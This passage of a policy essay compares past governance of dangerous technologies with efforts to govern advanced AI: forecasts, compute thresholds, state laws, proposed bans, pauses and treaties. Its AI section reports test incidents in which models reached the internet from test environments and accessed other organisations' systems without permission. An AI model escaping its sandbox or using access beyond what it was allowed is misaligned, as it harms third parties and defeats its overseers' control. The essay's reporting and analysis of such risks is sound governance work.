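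Mirror life is a case of the unilateralist's curse with very high stakes, because some people may want to make it even though it would bring the world little benefit. The specialists of 2018 wanted to make mirror cells mainly because it would be a remarkable feat. Kalra and colleagues worry about people who reject the warnings, think they can control the risks, or imagine that a mirror bacterium could be a controllable weapon. A government might make the last of these mistakes, since the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite an international treaty banning such weapons.

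Mirror life gives countries less reason to match their rivals than nuclear weapons did. In 1950 Truman concluded that America had to build a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets could, but making a mirror bacterium would not protect a country from someone else's. Kalra and colleagues therefore advise the United States to commit to never making one, even if it suspects another country of trying, and to work with China in particular. They think secrecy would be impractical and dangerous, because rivals might mistake secret defensive research for a weapons programme.

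An agreement would probably take years even so. The Law of the Sea Convention came into force 27 years after Pardo's speech. If a treaty on mirror life took that long, counting from the 2024 warning, it would come into force around 2051. RAND estimates that somebody could make the organism at any time from about 2036 to 2056. Fady suggests starting with a smaller step, a global moratorium on research explicitly meant to help create mirror cells. Nobody openly does such research, so governments could agree to the moratorium without stopping any existing experiments.

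## Advanced AI: institutions for capabilities not yet reached

Biologists appear to have stopped all work towards mirror bacteria, but several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Some of the old fears about such AI have already come true. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which their models reached further than intended. People disagree about how serious these incidents were.

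Three larger dangers were still speculative in early December 2026. Nobody had built a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody had permanently lost control of a powerful AI system. Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, existed only in part. For years, companies had used models to filter training data and speed up calculations on their chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, reserves the term "full RSI" for models that would build their own successors with no human involvement or understanding. He wrote that AI could not do this yet but might be able to in the near future.

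### Seventy-five years of warnings

Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine works too fast for people to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better one, and so on, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that people would build the first such machine before 2000.

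Good was wrong about the date. His argument gave a mechanism but no method, and there was probably little useful a government could have done about it in 1965 beyond paying someone to keep watch.

### Forecasts and their record

People now judge what AI will be able to do by extending past trends, surveying researchers, testing current models and asking forecasters for dates and probabilities. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of such forecasts with the results and finds that most people expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

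| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
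| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. He had also given only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

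Todd blames part of this on mistaking exponential growth for linear growth. On some tests, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. A score that starts at 2 per cent and doubles five times reaches 64 per cent, but someone who saw the first step and expected two more points each time would predict 12. Todd also says it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last. He often picked a number halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued.

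These misses are weaker evidence than the length of the table suggests, because most come from the same speed-up, and anyone who misjudged it would have got several rows wrong at once. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at about 65 per cent of the pace it described. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Todd himself expected the leading AI companies to earn more than now looks likely.

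The larger gap in this record is that nobody can score forecasts of danger. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field. Hinton said 10 per cent was a reasonable number to give governments for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but also said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent. Success in predicting scores on tests such as FrontierMath doesn't show which estimate is closer, and it isn't a good reason to trust a forecaster's own estimate of extinction risk.

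### If institutions set the pace

Todd and most other forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. This fits the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and that this will determine how fast society changes. For example, an AI system might design a drug in a week, but the clinical trials would still take years. Two of them made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

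Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions, for instance by finding ways to test drugs faster, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. Since they expect powerful models to be widely available, they would prepare for some models to be badly aligned or controlled by people who would misuse them.

Their argument is strongest for dangers that depend on wide adoption. Full recursive self-improvement might not, because a company could use one model to improve the next without waiting for hospitals to adopt it or regulators to approve it. They respond partly with evidence, pointing to what they call a "growing chasm" between tasks with easy-to-check answers, where AI has improved very fast, and open-ended work such as research. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Reviewers also reject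 many papers written by people, and the result applies only to the models tested. But they plan to repeat the experiment regularly, and it would be a useful warning if reviewers started accepting the papers.

### What exists already

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks since 2023, most of which rely on triggers. Such a framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists safeguards that the company promises to have ready before it releases a model with that capability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not shown that the model had done so. Like the staged plan for the International Seabed Authority, a trigger postpones most of the cost until somebody needs the safeguard.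 But the company writes the framework and runs the tests itself, and it can change both.

Governments have set up institutes to do some of this testing themselves. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States founded one soon after. In 2025 they became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. Their staff examine models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. The institutes cannot stop a release, but ministers can consult staff who have used the model. By contrast, Lyman Briggs's uranium committee in 1939 had to rely mostly on the physicists who wanted its funding.

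The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They review the evidence and report once a year, but are not supposed to recommend particular policies. A common account of the facts may help countries that have no AI laboratories of their own. But a yearly report is slow for a subject in which the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 40 to 94 per cent in about nine months.

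Some American states have gone further and passed laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

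At the federal level there is only a promise, a two-page accord that President Trump and senior figures from six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives all their reports. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements and Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

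In the newest arrangement, AI companies let outsiders work inside their laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. They would check safety practices, report incidents and track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. In October 2026 the company announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups in November, although it can also ask them to delay publication. Such access probably gives the public a better view than any of the laws do, since an assessor can see models that the company has not released, but the companies grant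 it voluntarily.

### Counting operations

A law that covers only the most powerful AI models needs a way to identify them. Legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer knows roughly what this number will be before training starts, and using it doesn't require agreement about what the finished model can do.

| Law | Models it covers | Other conditions |
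|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Heavier duties if the developer's yearly revenue is over $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Computing cost over $100 million; a lower limit for models copied from a larger one |
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | The European Commission can also designate models below the line |

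New York later amended its law to follow California's more closely.

Training compute can be a poor measure of a model's capabilities, as Anthropic showed on 4 December 2026 when it published its training record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders had usually overestimated how many operations the models used.

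Under California's definition, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model", even if it is the best in the world. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer and so must publish a framework. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the company's largest models exceeded the threshold. But developers must publish a safety report only when they release a new frontier model, so that duty would not cover Anthropic's smaller models. A company that had only trained models below the threshold could escape the law entirely, however capable those models were.

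Compute thresholds become outdated as training gets more efficient. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ next year and fall below California's threshold soon afterwards. In four years it would take about 4 × 10²⁴ and fall below Europe's. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring more companies and more harmless models under the law. SB 53 directs a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

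In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, a model's "loss", which is how badly it predicts text in the first stage of training. He suggested that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, and promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Companies can't evade such a limit by using a more efficient training method, because that lowers the loss just as more compute would.

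Kaplan welcomed the idea and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks to using it as a limit. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company that stopped at the agreed loss could keep making its model more capable. The measure does apply to unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include three, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model was well ahead of the best one on sale. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered that model.

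Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of companies' computing that goes to research on new capabilities. Each company would log the chip hours spent on every job and classify the job as such research or something else. In their example, the research share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and just over half of the total goes to serving customers. They admit that basic logs would not be enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent with further checks. The hard part may be deciding which jobs count as research on new capabilities, since research on controlling a model can also make it more useful.

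### Defining what to ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would outlaw superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the ban would cover any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

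This definition is much wider than the usual one. It requires a system only to match humans on a "broad range" of tasks, and doesn't say which humans. AI already does better than most people at mathematics, programming and translation, and a prosecutor could reasonably call that a broad range. An engineer who risks prison would want to know in advance whether the definition covers their system. The official vocabulary makes this harder. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the government's term for a customer service chatbot is now nearly the same as the term being defined.

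The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. This is sensible, because a ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The summary illustrates some of the difficulty, since it would have the new department remove dangerous capabilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and Anthropic's test incidents show that existing models have at least some of that ability.

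The sponsors could reply that they want to cover today's most advanced systems, since they propose to pause that work anyway. That position is coherent, but it gives up the main advantage of acting early, which is that nobody has much to lose yet. The sponsors would be confronting an industry that already earns more than $100 billion a year.

Some people in the AI industry support the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer in favour, but gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban that applies only to Americans. He has long been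 one of the best-known sceptics of AI companies' promises, so his opposition is not a defence of the companies.

Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That term would also need a definition, because AI companies already use AI in nearly everything they do. Amodei would require a company that built a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. People could still argue about what "significantly" means, but an inspector with access to a company's logs can check a date much more easily than a model's intelligence.

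### Six weeks in November

Anthropic had by then postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. He explained that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

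Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put the six-week delay into their model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay and can use what they learned to train the January model.

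In the same model, waiting periods delay automation more than the pretraining delay does, because they apply to every new frontier model rather than once. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Keeping this up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. With Amodei's 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

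These are medians from a model of events that have never happened, and Lifland warns that the uncertainty is high. The AI Futures estimate also measures only how much later dangerous AI arrives. It leaves out the possibility that six weeks spent on security could prevent a theft, which might matter more than a few days of delay.

### An authority for the world

If one company or country slows down, others may overtake it, so many people have proposed international control. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers use their models.

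MIRI researchers published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor smaller ones. Owners would have to keep all but the smallest clusters of AI chips in registered buildings that inspectors could visit. Bensinger and colleagues, who also work with MIRI, justify such strict limits by saying they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

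The threshold determines how much such an authority has to watch. Suppose one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 100 days it does about 3.5 × 10²¹, so a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips, which fill a large data centre that inspectors could find fairly easily. A run of 10²⁴ takes about 290 chips, and inspectors would have trouble finding every cluster of that size.

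Anthropic's disclosure therefore worried people who had counted on monitoring chips. In backslashN's reading, one plan for a slowdown lets researchers publish better training methods freely, assuming that inspectors are watching every data centre large enough to use them dangerously. If leading models already take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, that assumption may soon be false. The MIRI draft avoids some of this problem because it would also restrict research on better methods, but such research is harder to monitor than data centres.

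Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard for a deal. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei puts much less weight on a treaty. He supports safety talks with China and a hotline for reporting incidents, but also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

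Governments could also prepare without choosing a plan. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises RAND's advice that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, partly by developing the technology to verify an agreement that nobody has yet made. Developing verification seems the easiest of these proposals to defend, since it takes years and would be useful under almost any treaty. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly drawn from around the world, independent of companies and governments, decide the pace of development. This might be fairer than a deal between two powers, but the assembly would still need those powers to enforce its decisions.

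### The case against acting early

Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it can't be done and would be harmful, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and sick people would wait longer for treatments. He also believes that careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would also lose a great deal from a pause, though he says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

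Kapoor and colleagues raise a different objection, that slowing down can buy time but may lead people to treat the existing order as the goal. Their example is self-driving cars, which they say people resist even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They also think some of the industry's harshest critics share its main mistake of assuming that whatever AI can do will quickly transform society.

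Early rules can also be badly designed. Legislators wrote a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations into law in 2025, and by the end of 2026 most of one leading company's new models fell below it. This is more a reason to make rules easy to revise than to have none. SB 53 still got companies to publish their safety plans, and a legislature can change a number more easily than it can write a new law after an accident.

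Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a year of extra care is enough, the United States might be able to slow down alone for that year and keep its lead. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, in which case the United States could not slow down for long enough without China's agreement.

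## What the cases share and what carries over to AI

In the table below, years of warning run from the first serious idea or warning to a working technology, or to December 2026 if nobody has one yet.

| Case | Years of warning | How people judged whether it was possible | Who could do it | Benefit of having it | Did others have to hold back? | Institution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
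| Atomic bomb | 12 | One man's guess, then experiments | A few laboratories, then a few governments | Very large in wartime | Yes | Journal committee, then military secrecy | Built in 1945; Soviet test in 1949 |
| Igniting the air | 3 | Calculation, with measurements only afterwards | One project | That of the bomb | No | None | The air did not ignite |
| Hydrogen bomb | 10 | Calculation, expert odds, then a full test | Two governments | Disputed | Yes, for a ban | Advisory committee, no agreement | American test in 1952, Soviet in 1955 |
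| Recombinant DNA | 2 | Working technique; tests of the harm came later | Several laboratories | Large | Yes | NIH guidelines and committee | Work resumed with no demonstrated harm |
| Molecular assemblers | 40 so far | Theory and computer models | Nobody yet | Very large, if they work | Yes | Voluntary guidelines, a research centre | None built |
| Seabed mining | 59 so far | Cost estimates and prototypes | A few groups of companies | Modest so far | Yes | International Seabed Authority | No commercial mining and no mining code |
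| Code-breaking quantum computer | 32 so far | A published algorithm, then estimates of the machine's size | Nobody yet | Large for spies | No | Open contest, standards, deadlines | Replacement of encryption under way |
| Mirror bacteria | 34 so far, 2 since the main warning | Review by specialists | Nobody yet | Small | Yes | None that binds anyone | Work appears to have stopped |
| Superintelligence | 75 so far | Trends, tests, surveys and forecasts | Nobody yet, but several companies are trying | Very large | Yes, for a slowdown | Company frameworks, testing institutes, some laws | Undecided |

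A longer warning did not lead to better preparation. Biologists had about two years between the first telephone call to Berg and a working technique, and they still organised a pause and drew up a set of rules. People have had 40 years to prepare for assemblers and 75 for machines that surpass human abilities. The early warnings were mostly too vague to act on. Practical work tended to begin once somebody had identified a specific danger, as Shor did when he published an algorithm and Berg's committee did when it named two types of experiment.

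Expert dismissals weren't reliable predictions either. Rutherford was proved wrong within twelve years, while Smalley's dismissal of assemblers has held for 25 years, and the quantum sceptics could still be right. Enthusiasts did no better. Pardo expected large-scale seabed mining within a decade, and Good expected a machine cleverer than people before 2000. The forecasts that look best now gave odds and a date. The 1949 advisers gave a better-than-even chance of a hydrogen bomb within five years, and Mosca gave a 1 in 7 chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2026. But these are only two forecasts, and no single outcome could have proved either wrong.

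Seven of the nine cases needed other people to hold back, but in most of them that restraint has not really been tested. Nobody knows how to build an assembler or a mirror bacterium, and seabed miners seem to have stayed away mainly because mines on land were cheaper. In the three finished tests, physicists published their fission papers, both superpowers built the hydrogen bomb, and biologists held back for only seven months, on a small part of their work that they expected to resume. In these cases, nobody spent decades giving up a large benefit they could have had for themselves.

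Rules lasted longer when people could easily change them. The NIH kept revising its guidelines, and *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) traces parts of the Asilomar recommendations into the NIH guidelines of the 1990s. By contrast, governments needed a new international agreement to remove the ceiling on seabed production, and California's compute threshold was already missing leading models within a year. The Asilomar scale was detailed too, so detail alone wasn't the problem. Its categories were presented as interim, so people could change them without admitting failure.

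### Six features of hard cases

In 2016, AI Impacts listed six features that make it hard to act early on a danger: the problem is unlike earlier ones; respected scientists aren't very worried about it; the prediction is more complicated than the basic physics of climate change; the remedy is useful for little else; people make one attempt, with little feedback on whether it is working; and they start at least fifteen years before they expect the danger.

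Some people had suggested that AI safety work had all six features, and that very few successful efforts did. AI Impacts wanted to know whether such efforts usually fail or are rarely attempted, since only frequent failure would be a reason for pessimism. It looked mainly at Szilard and judged his secret patent a reasonably good example. It also considered H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs, which fits less well because people write novels for many other reasons.

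The scores below for Szilard's patent follow AI Impacts. The others are rough judgements based on the history of each case. A dash means the feature hardly applies.

| Effort | Novel | Scientists unconcerned | Complex prediction | Narrow remedy | Little feedback | Fifteen years' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's patent, 1934 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Probably |
| Ignition calculation, 1942 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
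| Proposed ban on hydrogen bomb tests, 1952 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Pause on recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Nanotechnology guidelines, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Seabed negotiations, 1967 | Partly | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| New encryption, 2015 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Roughly |
| Mirror life warning, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Perhaps |
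| AI safety, as people described it in 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety now | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

Szilard's patent and the nanotechnology guidelines have the most of the six features, and neither achieved much that can be identified. The clearest successes, the pause on recombinant DNA and the new encryption, have few. This suggests that the features do make early action harder, though part of the pattern may be an illusion, since success is hard to recognise with little feedback. The hydrogen bomb is an exception, because a test ban had few of the features and still nobody proposed it to Stalin. The main obstacle was rivalry, which isn't one of the six.

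AI no longer fits the list well. Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent scientists are worried, although many of their colleagues disagree. Tests and incidents give companies feedback that Szilard never had. Better monitoring and security are useful for today's models as well as future ones. Amodei thinks AI might soon build its own successors, which would leave far less than fifteen years. The shorter lead makes the danger easier to take seriously but gives people less time to act. Some features on the list still apply. Nobody has dealt with a superintelligence before, and a permanent loss of control would, by definition, allow no second attempt. Rivalry, which defeated the test ban, now also affects AI.

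### Borrowing from nuclear history

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Scholars often take different lessons from the same events.

Ord concludes from the Soviet spying that AI secrets would leak too, so a laboratory could not count on a lead comfortable enough to leave its safety work until the last minute. Zaidi and Dafoe worry more about secrecy itself, because it can damage an organisation's judgement and the trust countries need to cooperate. Issues in Science and Technology adds that American officials used the post-war secrecy rules against their critics, whose lawyers often could not see the information in the critics' cases. A laboratory could reasonably accept all of this and still guard its models from theft, as long as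 outsiders can check its safety work.

Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the failed Baruch Plan because the shock of Hiroshima briefly made radical ideas respectable. Boudreaux and colleagues think its failure shows that rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead. They point out that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each could destroy the other. If that is the right lesson, it is discouraging for early preparation, since countries would agree to limits only after somebody had built the dangerous technology.

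Many of the works discuss an international agency for AI modelled on the one for atomic energy. Most stress the difficulties: software is harder to track than uranium, private companies lead the work, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Baker is more hopeful and argues that inspections could work if inspectors concentrated on chips and developed their methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but note that chips give off no radiation to detect and that anyone can copy a finished model once it is out.

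Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid approaches that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is fair, but if similarities and differences both count as lessons, almost nothing could discredit the comparison. Hatz also included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, which leaves out most scholars who considered the comparison and found it useless.

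### Four technologies and three futures

Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, compares AI with four technologies instead of one, using these criteria.

| Criterion | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering, around 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
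| Physical parts that somebody can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer then describes three possible futures for AI. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, an international system like the nuclear one might work. If the risks are minimal, governments could pay for some research and leave most decisions to engineers and companies, as the United States did with the Internet. The hardest case is AI that is dangerous but cheap to make. Vermeer suggests governing it more like genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on rules, and warns against repeating what governments did with encryption.

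In the 1970s the National Security Agency tried to stop public funding of research on codes, and told an engineering society that a conference on the subject would break the rules on arms exports. It then started talking to academics, and for a while they agreed on a limited review of research. But the government went on treating strong encryption as a munition after banks and online shops had come to depend on it, and the agreement broke down. Determined users got strong encryption anyway. Engineers had also built weak versions into common standards to satisfy the export rules, and researchers were still finding the resulting security holes in 2023.

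When Vermeer wrote in 2024, the most capable AI looked fairly close to the nuclear case, at least in cost. It may now be moving towards the cheap and dangerous case. Anthropic has trained some leading models with less computing power than outsiders thought necessary. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and that companies and small groups keep publishing better ways to train one model on computers in many places. Nobody knows how far this can go before governments lose the ability to restrain AI. A nuclear-style agency might suit the AI of 2026 but be useless a few years later, so anyone who means to try one has a reason to start sooner.

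### AI is already in wide use

None of the other technologies had a billion users when people were deciding how to control it. AI is also useful for nearly everything, unlike an atomic bomb. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) therefore compares AI to nuclear technology in its worst risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to personal computers and the Internet in the way it spreads. On this view, most uses need ordinary tools such as audits and liability law, while the extreme ones need capability thresholds and international coordination.

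This seems sensible, but Makrehchi is also reassured that societies eventually learned to govern every earlier upheaval. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can only look back on disasters that someone survived, as Tegmark and Bostrom noted about colliders.

The lie detector is an example of what happens when rules arrive after a product. Issues in Science and Technology recounts that an American court rejected lie-detector evidence in the 1920s, and scientists have helped keep it out of most trials since. But the courts could not control its use outside trials, and by 1983 employers were giving more than a million tests a year to decide whom to hire.

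So the objection works well against proposals to treat AI as one thing that governments could simply stop, but it is weaker against limits on a specific capability that nobody has yet, such as full recursive self-improvement. There may, however, be no obvious moment when a company achieves it.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas argues that histories tend to mention abandoned technologies only in footnotes, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Teller planned a 10,000-megaton bomb, 200 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded, but nobody built it. Historians may also wrongly assume that a government dropped a weapon because it would never have worked.

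Critics of precaution often claim that regulators waste effort on imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, checked 88 alleged examples from health and environmental policy and confirmed only four as false alarms: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unclear.

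This doesn't show that fears about unbuilt technologies are usually right. Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists later had high confidence that the risk didn't exist. They excluded alarms that nobody acted on or that remained unresolved, and most fears about speculative technologies are one or the other. Recombinant DNA isn't among the four false alarms, though the NIH's first rules would arguably qualify.

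It is even harder to know what would have happened if people had acted differently. The air over New Mexico would not have caught fire even if no one had done the calculation. A better question may be whether a decision was sensible given what people knew. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) offers a mathematical model of such decisions, in which people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Developing it is risky because they can't undo it, but waiting delays benefits they would rather have now.

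The value of a pause depends largely on what people learn during it. Suppose a technology is worth 10 if it is safe and −200 if it isn't, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it isn't. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, or −11. Suppose also that waiting a year loses 1. If people learn during that year whether the technology is safe, they can build it only if it is, and waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8. If they learn nothing, they have lost 1 and face the same risk as before.

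*Technology Speed Limits* argues that a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful models have since done no significant harm and have taught people a lot. That may be right, but taking a risk can be a bad decision even if it turns out well, and the people who signed the letter did not know how the next three years would go.

### Will people build everything they can?

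Some people think that restraint can only delay a technology. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls a version of this view the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless science and technology effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It also holds that if people neglect one route, progress elsewhere will open another or make the first easy enough to need little effort.

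Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to reach, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. He also points out that people may have a capability without using it. The conjecture can also be true even if some possible devices are never built. If the important capability is making mirror-image drugs, chemists can obtain it without anyone making a mirror bacterium.

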